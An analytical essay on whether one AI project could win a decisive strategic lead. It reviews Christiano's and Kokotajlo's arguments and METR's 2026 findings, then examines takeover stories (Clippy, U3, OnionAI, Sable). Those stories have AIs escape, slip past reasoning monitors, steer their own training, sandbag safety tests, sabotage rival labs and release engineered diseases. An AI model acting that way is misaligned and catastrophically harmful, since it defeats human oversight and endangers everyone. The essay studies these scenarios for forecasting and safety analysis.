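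The ratio also compares the leader with only one follower, while a takeover has to succeed against everyone. In his contribution to Grace's summary, Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. That requires a four-year lead at *g* = 10 and a two-year lead at *g* = 100. A six-month lead would be enough only if capability grew 100-million-fold each year. A state, or a project with a much larger budget, would need a smaller lead.

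One reader of Grace's summary thought Christiano's requirement was too strict, because a project could win by stealing from the rest of the world, or by capturing a small but crucial part of it, such as the major armies. Christiano replied that the rest of the world is good at theft and force too. He thought other people would be more likely to confiscate a dominant company's assets than to let the company steal theirs.

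A lead must also last long enough to be useful. Suppose an AI with a six-month lead designs a weapons system that takes eight months to build. By the time the weapons are ready, the follower has a better AI than the one that designed them. A follower much further behind may still be able to protect itself. A state with nuclear missiles could deter an opponent with ten times its capability, unless that opponent could disable nearly all of the missiles at once.

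### Kokotajlo's thirty-year lead

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a single winner doesn't require a fast takeoff, as many people had taken Bostrom's argument to mean. Even assuming Christiano's forecast that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, he put the chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage at 30% or more.

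He started from military history, claiming that several times in the past 300 years the strongest country could have defeated the entire world of 30 years earlier. For example, he thought the Germany of 1939 could have conquered the world of 1910. Thirty years of progress would take 3 years at 10 times the speed, and 0.3 years, or less than four months, at 100 times the speed. Leads of that size are fairly common between technology companies.

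One reader disputed the historical claim, pointing out that Germany in 1939 did not have enough fuel or munitions in reserve and that the industry of 1910 could not have supplied them, so the tanks would have stopped. Kokotajlo thought that Germany would have conquered western Europe first and adapted its factories. He also compared whole countries but applied the result to a single project. A country 30 years ahead has better factories, weapons and medicine, but if only one of its companies is 30 years ahead, the advantage is limited to that company.

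He also misapplied the numbers. In his illustration, the leader's advantage shrinks to six months, which he equated with 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution, but his own multipliers give 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead therefore reaches his 30-year threshold only if progress is at least 60 times faster.

The lead lasts only if the project keeps its discoveries secret. Kokotajlo did not expect leaks and spying to speed up as much as research, because they depend partly on people working their way into organisations. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four years to build a bomb. He also did not expect the leader to run out of money, since AI companies can operate at a loss for years. DeepMind was then losing its parent company roughly a billion dollars a year.

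Kokotajlo argued that one project can stay ahead even if the rest of the world does more research, because it can use everything others publish as well as its own secrets. If the world publishes 1,000 ideas, and the leader keeps another 50 secret while its nearest rival keeps 20, the leader can use 1,050 ideas and the rival 1,020. A coalition could remove this advantage only by hiding its own research, and large groups are bad at keeping secrets. He also noted that the second- to tenth-strongest countries could usually defeat the strongest if they united, but they rarely do. He expected two or three alliances of similar strength.

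Christiano answered that the coalition would not need a treaty, because ordinary trade would have the same effect. Companies that sell their technology earn money for more research, and a project that sells nothing falls behind them in equipment. In a very fast boom, an investor rich enough to fund the leading project one year might be comparatively poor a few years later. But he accepted that a major world power could pull ahead of the others and win a war, and that this could happen faster as progress sped up.

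Another participant in the discussion suggested that a company could sell the use of its AI without selling the method, as Google does with its search engine. Most leading AI companies now do this, charging customers for answers while keeping the weights on their own computers. A leader can therefore earn money from its technology without giving all of it away, which weakens Christiano's objection.

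### Ideas and clock time

Kokotajlo later found a more serious problem, which he said none of his critics had noticed. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means "decisive strategic advantage"), he wrote that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time.

Suppose that the world discovers 100 useful ideas a year and one project has 300 that nobody else knows, which puts it three years ahead. If everyone's progress then becomes ten times faster, the others can discover those 300 ideas in less than four months. Kokotajlo's threshold at that speed is a three-year lead, so the project would need 3,000 secret ideas. The threshold of 30 years at the old pace also equals 3,000 ideas, so the faster pace does not reduce the number the project needs.

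He compared the projects to two identical cars entering a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart. The projects behave this way if each one's speed comes entirely from its own discoveries. But if 90% of a project's new ideas come from public research, most of the acceleration comes from outside, like a strong wind pushing both cars at once. The distance between them then grows a little, while the time between them shrinks a great deal.

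In a widely shared takeoff, a lead shortens automatically. Keeping a three-year lead would be almost as hard as extending one from three years to 30 during the twentieth century. Kokotajlo told a reader that this led him to nearly the opposite of his original conclusion.

He still believed that the lead needed for a decisive advantage shrinks as progress speeds up, and that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are common. He thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have a large enough lead. In response to Christiano's distinction between companies and world powers, he added that a company might gain control of its government through lobbying and other political influence instead of fighting it. He usually imagined that AIs would have taken over the company first.

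### The gaps in 2026

Several companies are now near the frontier, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google the strongest. The best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are Chinese and some months behind. This looks more like close competition than a race with one runaway leader. But a six-month lag is a 3.2-fold gap when growth is tenfold a year and a 10-fold gap when it is a hundredfold a year. If growth speeds up, followers could stay six months behind and still fall further behind in capability.

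*Distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, may be one reason the followers are so close. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this to American models on an industrial scale, The Next Web reported. In November, Reuters reported that a US official called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, American companies could widen their lead by restricting access to their best models, though they would lose customers. If distillation is a smaller factor, restricting access would slow the followers less.

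The best evidence for a widening lead comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. It spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research, including data on unreleased models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

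If the old pace was tenfold growth a year on some measure, twice that pace is a hundredfold, because the AI now makes two years' progress in one. What this does to a rival that was six months behind depends on the rival's own pace:

- If the rival continues at the old pace, it will be 18 months behind after a year.
- If its own AI gives it the same boost six months later, it stays six months behind, and the ratio between the two grows from 3.2 to 10.
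- If both speed up together, for example because they can buy the same AI tools, the rival needs only three months to reach the leader's current position.

The evidence doesn't clearly favour one of these. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's finding fits what both OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying about their own progress, so at least one major rival has probably accelerated too. Companies that sell their models pass some of the speed-up on to followers, but models they use only internally don't help rivals in this way.

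METR's estimate drops from about 2 to 1.4 when it includes models from other developers. A growing lead for Anthropic could explain the drop, but Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes two other explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Neither implies that its lead is growing. The main estimate of about 2 is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and different methods of analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

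Even at twice the old pace, Anthropic does not seem to have reached Bostrom's crossover. If half of its current progress comes from the acceleration and AI accounts for 80% of that half, AI contributes about 40% of the total. This calculation is rough because it leaves out the help AI gave before the acceleration and assumes that the contributions of people and AIs simply add up. But 40% is close enough to half that the crossover could be near. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, while Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research, given in his 80,000 Hours interview, is the end of 2028.

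Companies also have good reasons to keep such progress secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. Kokotajlo's argument depends on this kind of hoarding. The redactions suggest that Anthropic believes it knows things its competitors do not. They also suggest that a leak could help those competitors catch up.

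Secrecy makes it harder for anyone else to tell when a lead is becoming dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR had extensive access to private data. A rival laboratory or a foreign government would have much less information, and might form an alliance against the leader too late, or against a company that was not ahead.

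## Short takeover stories from Gwern's Clippy to Clymer's U3

An AI that could take over the world in a week would need a lead of only about a week. *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* is about such an AI, and other laboratories hardly appear in it. Clymer's U3 takes about two years and has to deal with rival nations. OnionAI, in Jakub Growiec's *The Best of All Possible Worlds* (2025), still sabotages competitors long after it has taken control.

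### Clippy's week

Gwern titled the parts of his story with lengths of time, from "1 Second" to "1 Century". In the first second, a researcher at an invented technology company called MoogleBook starts another run of a program called HQU because a reviewer has asked him for error bars. By "1 Minute" he has gone out drinking. HQU breeds neural networks by trial and error and gives more computing power to the ones that score best on a huge range of tasks.

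By "1 Hour", HQU has learned that seizing control of its surroundings generally solves problems, and a small, lucky improvement has begun to compound. In "1 Day", it forms the concept of itself as an agent in a world. It then reads an old web page about Clippy, an AI that turns on its makers. HQU's training rewards it for predicting text, so it works out what Clippy would do next, and it notices how closely Clippy's situation resembles its own. It puts the chance that it is Clippy at 0.001%, and later at 0.1%. Even a tiny chance influences what HQU does, because an AI that ruled the world could set its own reward as high as it liked. It begins to act a little like Clippy, takes this as further evidence that it is Clippy, and escapes onto the internet.

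"1 Week" runs from one Friday to the next. Clippy steals money, rents computers with it, and by Sunday has broken into a billion devices. On Monday it turns people against one another online and destroys LevAIthan, the government's AI. On Tuesday it captures a secret private supercomputer and starts training a larger successor. On Wednesday a few people understand what they are facing, and on Thursday they begin ordering parts of the internet to shut down. The companies that obey stop running, but much of Clippy does not. Clippy2, the successor, is ready the same day. It matches the best human minds at almost everything, and there are soon a thousand copies of it.

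By the section headed "1 Month", the AI has killed humanity and has no opponents left on Earth. It launches the remaining long-range missiles, apparently to begin spreading into space. The story's last three headings have no text under them.

### The machine learning of 2022

Gwern hoped *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* would "defamiliarize the 2022 state of machine learning". In the online discussion of the story, he explained that he wanted people to read it twice, first dismissing the technical language as made up, then following the links and finding that many of the ideas came from real papers. He later added a reading mode that hides the links until the reader reaches the end.

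Much of the plot depends on three of those ideas. A network can suddenly learn to solve a whole class of problems, and its developers may see only a small bump in their averaged graphs. A model that predicts text can imitate any character in its training data, including a murderous AI. And an AI can directly improve its performance by using extra computation to search through more possible moves.

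Gwern puts rough numbers on the last of these. Ten times as much computation might add 200 points on the Elo scale, which chess players use to predict results, and raise an even chance of winning to about 75%. By the same rule, a hundredfold increase adds 400 points and gives a 91% chance. By Sunday night Clippy has more than 10,000 times the computation it started with, which would give it a 99% chance against an opponent that has gained none. If a rival AI had broken into just as many computers, the chances would be even again.

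Readers who knew the field were divided. One had read many of the papers and still could not tell how HQU's parts fitted together. Another, who had written software for supercomputers, thought it absurd that HQU could run across scattered rented machines at even a hundred-thousandth of its original performance. This objection matters to the plot because if Clippy ran only a hundred times slower than Gwern supposed, its week would last almost two years, and rival laboratories would have time to catch up.

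Other readers doubted that control of the internet would lead so quickly to control of the physical world. One pointed out that power stations would soon shut down once people started dying. Gwern replied that computers need far less electricity than a whole civilisation, and that Clippy would have plenty of time to solve the problem. The reader still expected the hard part to come after the humans died, when Clippy would spend years rebuilding mines, factories and power stations with whatever robots it had. Clippy would have those years only if no other AI had survived.

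### Why nobody competes with Clippy

Gwern's story partly explains the missing rivals. After an earlier AI called FluttershAI caused an incident, governments formed the Taipei Entente, which requires developers to give a month's notice and get an ethics board's approval for any training run above 50,000 petaflop-days. (A petaflop-day is the work a computer does in a day at a quadrillion operations a second.) FluttershAI is thought to have needed more than 75,000 petaflop-days, so the limit looks safe. HQU stays below it, partly because the researcher would miss his deadline if he had to ask permission. The rule therefore holds back larger models that might have matched Clippy, but lets HQU, which becomes Clippy, go unnoticed.

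LevAIthan, which has about a hundred times HQU's computation, is the only other AI in the story with a chance of changing the result. It serves a government and has no plans to rule the world. Its builders have divided it into many small models, each less capable than a person, which communicate in language that people can read. They occasionally replace one with a human so that any secret code between the models would fail.

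These precautions make LevAIthan slow. Gwern cites Amdahl's law, the principle that the part of a job you can't speed up limits how fast the whole job can go. If people have to do 5% of LevAIthan's work, the system can't run more than 20 times faster than people working alone, however fast its models are. LevAIthan takes much of Monday to conclude that somebody should shut everything down. The managers who read this have no authority to do so. They order a second run to check the conclusion, and Clippy strikes while they are checking.

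So speed alone is not enough to defeat LevAIthan, and Clippy has to destroy it by force. If LevAIthan's overseers had let it act without asking them, Clippy might have met a much larger AI on its fourth day of freedom. The overseers would then also have had to trust that AI.

Clippy hurries because of the researchers, not rival AIs. When it first escapes, it has only one copy outside the company and can't tell whether they have noticed. Hiding for years or decades would give it better odds if they haven't, but would be fatal if they have, so it decides to move fast. The researcher is in fact still asleep, so Gwern calls this Clippy's biggest mistake, though an understandable one. Clippy reasons the same way at the end, when it thinks the universe is probably empty but launches the missiles because it can't be completely sure.

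The copies stay on the same side by sharing what they learn. Each works on its own problems and sends changes to the others, although a full exchange takes several hours. Small specialised copies take instructions from larger ones. No copy deserts, and Clippy2 minds losing one no more than a person minds losing a skin cell.

This is less convincing for Clippy2, because Clippy trains it from scratch and Gwern does not explain why the new model wants what the old one wanted. Clippy aims to raise its own reward, and two AIs with that aim can still be enemies if their rewards are separate. The story treats every version of Clippy as one character, so its most likely rivals never oppose it.

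### The "single actor" objection

*It looks like you're trying to take over the narrative*, a critique written soon after the story came out, criticizes Gwern for imagining a world with only one actor. It argues that if a general-purpose AI can find an easy way into a billion devices, thousands of AIs built to break into devices should have found it earlier. By the time Clippy arrived, other attackers would already control those devices, or the owners would have fixed them.

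One commenter answered that people who discover such flaws often sell them to governments, so the flaws can stay unfixed for years. Another accepted part of the criticism. He found it somewhat implausible that one engineer could produce Clippy when nobody else had good specialised models, and thought the plot must depend on regulation that holds larger models back. But he did not expect specialised models to win in general, because the developers of a general model can spread its cost over many uses and so can afford to make it much bigger.

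The critique is strongest against the first weekend, when Clippy has little hardware and depends on finding things everyone else has missed. Later, its size gives it an advantage. Events since 2022 also suggest that an escaped AI would encounter other AIs. In July 2026, two OpenAI models went out of control and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and a Chinese open-source model helped with the defence (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*).

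Having more AIs might stop Clippy but still not save any humans. The commenter who defended general models pointed out that competing companies still pay their taxes and cooperate on national defence. Competing AIs might likewise agree that humans are a security problem, remove them, and then go on competing.

### U3 and the rival nations

This account of Clymer's plot is based on a published, AI-generated abstract and a published response to the story. The story begins in early 2025. U3 pretends to cooperate while it takes over its company's research and becomes superintelligent. It secretly gains control of its makers' computer systems and sabotages their safety measures. It then spreads around the world, to rival nations and independent networks.

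Next, U3 fabricates intelligence that draws the major powers into a conventional war, so that they can't resist U3. It then releases engineered diseases, and societies collapse. Using hidden industrial bases it has prepared and human helpers it has recruited, U3 grows faster than what remains of the world's governments. The few surviving people end up in places that it manages.

U3 uses its rivals, whereas Clippy mostly avoids them. A country that obtains a copy of the leading AI has usually closed the gap with the leader, but if the copy is still loyal to U3's goals, the country has instead let U3 in. The copy can work undisturbed if its new owners don't know it is there. If they do know, and train it further for their own purposes, they might change its goals and create the rival AI that U3 would most want to avoid.

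The war could also help U3 against rival laboratories, because the governments it weakens are the ones most able to protect or take over an AI project. But it risks destroying power stations and chip factories that U3 needs, which may be why U3 builds its own industrial bases first. The war could also lead governments to spend far more on AI, much as the Second World War led the United States to build the atomic bomb.

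In *Should AIs be Encouraged to Cooperate?*, the blogger Peter McCluskey (2025) attributes U3's killing of most of humanity mainly to the threat it expects from later AIs. On his reading, the first AI able to attempt world conquest sees that others with different goals will soon follow. It could try to persuade them or make a deal, but it decides that it has to act violently before they become dangerous.

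McCluskey gave less than a 5% chance that a leading AI would want to attempt such a conquest within ten years. He was more interested in similar cases where the leader has only a slight advantage. Such an AI might win a war now, but it can't count on a better chance later because the others are close behind. If it is also cautious and unsure of itself, a small change in its attitude to other AIs could decide whether it attacks or negotiates.

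He therefore suggested that developers make their AIs somewhat more willing to cooperate with one another. They could add training examples in which AIs merge their goals or settle disputes in a kind of parliament. They could also train several AIs together, or train them to dislike conflict. He wanted the data to include evidence that AIs trained on similar material tend to have similar goals, since an AI that believed this would expect to give up less in a compromise. He also worried that stories in which the next AI is always hostile could become self-fulfilling. In Gwern's story, HQU becomes dangerous this way, by reading about Clippy, and one reader worried that web crawlers could find the story.

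AIs that cooperate more easily could also conspire more easily. In *Cooperation with and between AGI's*, McCluskey (2022) had already compared the Foresight Institute's hope that cooperation would reduce the danger with Yudkowsky's warning about collusion among powerful AIs. In the later essay, he proposed suppressing cooperation when developers are checking whether an AI is deceiving them, and encouraging it almost everywhere else. He admitted that training an AI to make this distinction would be harder than making it more cooperative in general.

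McCluskey's proposal probably wouldn't have helped the people in Clymer's story. He assumed an AI that mostly shares human interests and uses violence only to defend its goals against other AIs. U3 has hidden goals that conflict with human ones, and the abstract gives human resistance as U3's reason for starting the war. Even if U3 had trusted every future AI to keep a bargain, it would still have had a reason to get humans out of the way. McCluskey concluded that more cooperation would make a big difference only in situations he considered unlikely. He thought the leading AI would most likely decide that it couldn't win a war. Otherwise, it might see a clear need for war and a clear way to win, and then a slight preference for cooperation would not stop it.

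### OnionAI and the eleven laboratories

The story by Growiec, an economist in Warsaw, deals with rivals more directly than Gwern's does. OnionAI deliberately does badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and OpenAI releases it in 2030. It hides copies of itself in 112 countries and finds that eleven laboratories are developing advanced AI. None of their current models threatens it, but a future one might, so it plans attacks on all eleven, including five that train their models offline. It arranges for a small company in Shanghai to take the blame. When OpenAI begins to train OnionAI2, OnionAI secretly takes over the process and uses the computing power to improve itself. It also makes the new model fail its safety tests so that OpenAI cancels it.

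Within months, OnionAI announces that it is in charge. The other companies soon stop building more capable models because they expect to lose a fortune when something interrupts the training. When Tencent quietly tries again at a new laboratory, OnionAI sabotages that too. A fictional version of the economist Robin Hanson admits that he expected a multipolar world and is surprised that the first such AI blocked all its competitors on its first attempt.

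OnionAI needs this campaign because for years it doesn't know how to build a much larger version of itself that would keep the same goals, which Clippy does in a day. In the meantime, a better AI from anyone, including its own maker, could replace it. It solves the problem by 2034. That year it kills 85% of humanity, and it kills the rest in 2036. One of the benefits it lists for the first killings is a smaller risk that somebody will build an AI that surpasses it.

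In their paper *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) defend the idea behind this plot. Software can be copied perfectly and at no cost, so one AI can run on all the hardware it can get, while a clever person has only one brain. They argue that even if several AIs appear at once, small differences in intelligence would probably grow as each AI adds hardware and improves itself, and one may eventually dominate.

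Every AI can copy itself, so copying is a weak reason to expect a single winner. It explains how an AI can fill the hardware it controls, but not why one AI would end up controlling nearly all hardware. The argument works only if the stronger AI keeps improving faster than the others or takes their computers, as OnionAI does. Growiec and Prettner expect humans to lose power and resources even if the AIs reach a lasting balance.

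### Speed, numbers and rival labs compared

| | Clippy | U3 | OnionAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | A week to dominate, a month to finish | About two years in all | Months to take control, six years to finish |
| Other AIs | One government AI, large but slow | None with its own goals in the abstract | Weaker models, and a successor in training |
| Rival labs | Hardly appear | Rival nations receive copies of U3 and go to war | OnionAI sabotages them until they give up |

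The time each AI needs to take control explains only part of the difference. OnionAI also wins quickly, but it leaves people alive and able to build another AI, so it has to keep watching them. Clippy removes that risk within a month by killing everyone. An AI that wants to keep humans around, whether because it needs their work or is fond of them, has many more potential rivals to prevent.

Prevention also has to work every time. If OnionAI has a 99% chance of stopping each laboratory, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 90% chance of stopping all eleven. If every laboratory tries once a year for six years, its chance of stopping all 66 attempts is about 51%. Growiec avoids this problem by having the laboratories give up, which is plausible for companies that answer to shareholders. A government that believed its survival was at stake might keep trying.

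All three AIs also happen to face weak opponents. LevAIthan has to wait for its managers, and OnionAI's competitors are mostly unfinished models. A laboratory may blame a ruined training run on bad luck and start again, but a finished AI of equal ability would be more likely to look for whoever sabotaged it.

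## The Sable story and its sabotage of rival developers

Sable, the AI in the middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has to spend years trying to make sure that nobody else finishes an equally capable AI. Bostrom's AI makes itself superintelligent before it prepares to take over, so by the time it needs a plan, hardly anyone could stop it. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, Sable escapes, gathers resources and causes a global catastrophe before it becomes superintelligent, and during most of that time a better AI from another laboratory could beat it.

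### Sixteen hours at Galvanic

Most of the first chapter, "Realization", takes place in a single night. Galvanic has just finished training Sable. According to SuperSummary, Sable, unlike earlier models, has a long-term memory like a person's, performs better the more machines it runs on at once, and reasons in vectors (long lists of numbers) instead of words. Galvanic tests it by having it work on a set of hard mathematical problems for 16 hours on 200,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation.

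AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the book with a video version, quotes the book's estimate that Sable's thinking amounts to over a trillion vectors. If each vector were worth one English word, a person would need 14,000 years to think them all.

Sable devotes about 13,000 parallel lines of thought to the mathematics and uses the rest to learn and to improve its own thinking, two habits that its training rewarded. After an hour it is thinking in a new internal language. Galvanic has trained it not to escape and has set alarms for reasoning about escape, but both precautions depend on Sable thinking much as it did before, so the alarms don't go off. Sable then realizes that it could achieve more if nobody confined it.

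Sable has no internet access, but it can influence its own next round of training. Developers train models by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly makes small changes to the weights so that whatever led to good answers becomes more likely. Sable knows that Galvanic will do this in the morning, and it arranges its thinking so that the update will strengthen its plan as well as its mathematical ability. It proves a few modest theorems. It could also prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem on the list, but holds the proof back to avoid attention. The engineers are pleased with the results and train on them. Days later Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers, and the copies running on their networks begin to coordinate.

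Yudkowsky and Soares thus explain why copies of an AI stay on the same side, which Gwern mostly took for granted. The morning's training disposes every later copy of Sable to work with the others, hide its abilities and follow the plan. But this explanation requires Sable to work out quite precisely, in one night, how a procedure it doesn't control will change a mind it has only just begun to understand. Galvanic could also change that mind again in the next round of training.

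### Why Sable puts off improving itself

In the second chapter, "Expansion", Sable steals its own weights, an eight-terabyte file, from Galvanic. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest several ways it might do this, but the story doesn't depend on any one of them. Sable also obtains 2,000 GPUs, on which an unmonitored copy runs continuously and directs the other copies.

The central copy now has 1% of the hardware it had in the laboratory, so repeating the computation of its first night would take about 67 days. Since Sable performs better on more machines, it probably also thinks less well than it did that night. The copies at Galvanic's customers help it, but a rival company with one large data centre could run a single model on far more hardware than Sable's headquarters has.

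Sable tries the obvious remedy, recursive self-improvement, but finds that it has the same alignment problem as its makers. Like Growiec's OnionAI, it would risk creating a more intelligent AI with different goals. Training a successor by gradient descent would produce goals different from Sable's own, and Sable is not yet clever enough to redesign itself by hand while keeping its goals intact.

Sable relies on gradient descent during its first night because Galvanic is going to update the model anyway, so Sable can only try to steer the result. It avoids gradient descent later because the training needed to produce a much more capable model is more likely to alter the model's goals than a small change to an existing one.

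Whether Sable should wait to train a successor depends on its competition. Suppose a successor trained now would certainly win but would have only a 50% chance of sharing Sable's goals. If Sable has an 80% chance of surviving until it can build one it trusts, it should wait. If competitors reduce that chance to 40%, it should train the successor now. Sabotaging competitors keeps Sable's chance of surviving high enough that waiting remains the better choice.

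Human developers have no such reason to wait. A company may worry about its next model's goals, but it doesn't need them to match the last model's. Sable's competitors can therefore keep training better AIs while Sable holds back. If Galvanic was a year ahead when it trained Sable, the next company would catch up after a year. If effective training compute kept growing about tenfold a year, as it has recently, that company's model after two years would have ten times as much as Sable. Sable needs three years to solve its problem, so even a one-year lead, which is long for the AI industry in 2026, would run out well before then.

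In the meantime, Sable gets stronger. It remembers what it learns, acquires more hardware, and builds versions of itself that are smarter in one narrow field and, in the book's word, "lobotomized" so that they follow orders. One of them specializes in biomedicine. Sable doesn't build one that specializes in AI research, which might solve its problem in months. Perhaps a system that could redesign minds would have to understand too much to stay narrow, and it would be strange for Sable to trust a specialist that understood Sable's mind better than Sable did.

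Galvanic distills each successful model into a cheaper one, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it made o3-mini from o3. Copies of Sable break into Galvanic and replace the finished weights of the new model, Sable-mini, with weights that Sable chose. Sable-mini is less of a risk to Sable than a successor would be, because it doesn't have to be smarter than Sable and so is presumably easier to check. Once Galvanic releases Sable-mini to the public, Sable can study and influence almost everyone on Earth.

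For the next two months, Sable quietly gathers money and recruits people. It befriends lonely users and swindles others. It takes remote jobs under false identities, influences lobbyists and supplies software to criminals. It also promotes research on robots and laboratory automation, which it would need to manage without human workers.

### Four kinds of sabotage

After another three months, competing AI projects become Sable's main concern, and it starts to sabotage their training runs, reputations, staff and chips. Superintelligence is still about two and a half years away, so a delay of a few months helps only if Sable can repeat it or if something else takes over in time.

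A developer whose training run fails loses time and money, then tries again. Developers save copies of a model as it trains, so if they notice the damage early they may lose only a few weeks. Sable would gain more from a run that seemed to go well but produced a disappointing model. The developer might conclude that its new method was no good and abandon it, which could set it back by years.

If a competitor is seven months from matching Sable when the sabotage begins, and each spoiled run delays it by four months, Sable has to spoil six runs in a row to hold it off for 31 months. Six consecutive failures would be hard to explain as bad luck. The competitor's engineers would probably look for a common cause and might ask friends at other companies whether they had had the same trouble.

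A scandal can ruin a company without destroying what it built. Somebody else will buy the chips and hire the staff, and the model will still exist. The buyer could even be a stronger competitor than the company that failed. A scandal large enough to hurt the whole industry would do longer-lasting damage, but it would also invite regulators to look at Galvanic, whose products Sable depends on.

Turning researchers against their employers could backfire. People who leave an AI company in anger often go on building AI. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and five years later it is one of the strongest developers. If Sable provoked a split like that, it might slow one competitor for a year but then have two to deal with. To avoid this, Sable would need the researchers to leave the field or join Galvanic.

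Flawed chips would affect the most developers, because many buy from the same few manufacturers. But Galvanic and the companies that run Sable buy chips too, so Sable would have to find a way to avoid the damage itself. The delay to a rival would also be short unless it lost most of its computing power. If effective training compute grows tenfold a year, losing half of it sets a rival back less than four months. Losing 90% causes a delay of one year, and losing 99% a delay of two. Engineers would soon notice a flaw that caused losses that large.

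None of these four measures would permanently stop a determined competitor, but they are more effective together. A team that has lost its best people is less likely to find out why its training run failed, and a company facing a scandal may be unable to raise money for another attempt. Each failure also has its own ordinary explanation, so investigators may not suspect that one opponent is behind all of them.

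Sable's sabotage works best against commercial companies, which need customers, investors and a good reputation. Some military AI laboratories are out of its reach because their networks have no outside connection. They also depend less on public confidence than companies do, because governments fund them and much of their work is secret. One of these laboratories could therefore beat Sable even if Sable delayed every company in the world.

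### The pandemic

Threatened by the remaining competitors, Sable turns to a much more drastic plan. It still relies on power stations, factories and the people who run them, so it can't kill everyone. It wants to weaken human control while choosing whom to save. The biomedical specialist designs a virus that causes a mild illness and, some time later, cancers. The virus spreads around the world before the authorities understand what has happened. A researcher at a virology institute takes the blame.

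People then give Sable the hardware its rivals need. Sable-mini can propose a treatment for an individual patient after an hour's analysis, so humanity uses every GPU in the world to run it. Researchers also make Sable-mini more efficient, halving the time per patient within a week. This work occupies many of the engineers who might otherwise have built a competitor.

This blocks rivals more completely than any of the earlier sabotage, but it may not last long. If one patient needs one GPU for an hour and the world has ten million GPUs, treating eight billion people once would take about 33 days, or 17 after the improvement. The chips would then be free for other work, including training new models.

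The other effects last longer. After six months, 10% of the world's population has died. A disproportionate number of the dead are AI researchers, because many attended a conference in San Francisco during the first days of the outbreak. The shortage of workers ends all resistance to automation. A year later the cancers begin to return, which presumably brings the patients back to Sable-mini. Factories build humanoid robots to replace the people who die. By then, a government that got rid of Sable would lose its doctors and much of its workforce.

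Sable can't get into an isolated laboratory's network, but the disease can still affect the laboratory because its staff can fall ill. And if "every GPU" includes the laboratory's own, its government has installed Sable's model on the isolated network. It is less clear why every government would agree to this. A government with a secret AI project might consider that project the most valuable thing it had left. It would also have a strong reason to try its own AI on the disease before letting another country's commercial product treat the entire population.

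The plot therefore works only if Sable-mini is much better at this task than any competing model. The earlier sabotage helps explain why it might be. Sable needs to spoil its competitors' training runs only until the outbreak, rather than for two and a half years, because the emergency holds them back after that, so a series of short delays could be enough.

A single surviving developer would be a serious problem for Sable. If a military laboratory kept its chips and enough healthy staff, the pandemic could leave it as the only place on Earth still developing more capable AI, with more than two years to overtake Sable. Sable also risks losing the electricity, repairs and spare parts it needs to survive. If anyone traced the disease to Sable while people still controlled the power supply, every government would want to shut it down.

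### From three years to a single day

The third chapter, "Ascension", begins three years after Sable left the laboratory. Sable finally understands how its own mind works. It writes a more intelligent version of itself with the same memories and preferences, and the new version does the same. Soon it is superintelligent. In about a week it develops molecular machines far more capable than those in living cells, then builds factories that can copy themselves, perhaps as often as once an hour.

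At that speed, Sable could beat a rival that was only a day behind, whereas for the previous three years it could have lost to a laboratory several months behind. If materials and energy did not run short, one factory that doubled every hour would become almost 17 million in a day, while a rival that reached the same stage a day later would have only its first.

In If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the particular machines are speculative and call the chapter their best guess about what is physically possible. They are more confident that a superintelligence would get close to the limits of physics than about how it would do so. The argument about rivals doesn't require such extreme machines. If the number of factories doubled every month, a rival a year behind would still face an opponent with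 about 4,000 times as many factories.

Humans die out, probably because Sable kills them deliberately. If it didn't, they would die from the heat of its power plants or the loss of sunlight. Sable converts the Earth and the other solid planets into computers, factories and probes, and sends the probes to other stars. They may eventually reach territory held by aliens who solved their own alignment problem and built a superintelligence that shares their values. Those aliens survive, but they can't expand into the galaxies Sable has claimed. The universe would then be multipolar, because Sable and the aliens developed too far apart for either to prevent the other's rise.

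### Why Yudkowsky and Soares told it this way

Yudkowsky and Soares write on the companion website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the story has only one AI as smart as Sable "in part because it's realistic."

The setting partly supports this. Galvanic trains Sable with methods nobody has used before, and its scientists don't know in advance what it will be able to do. The first company to try such methods could well have the only AI of its kind for a few months. After that, others would learn or rediscover the methods, and Sable would remain unique only if the sabotage worked.

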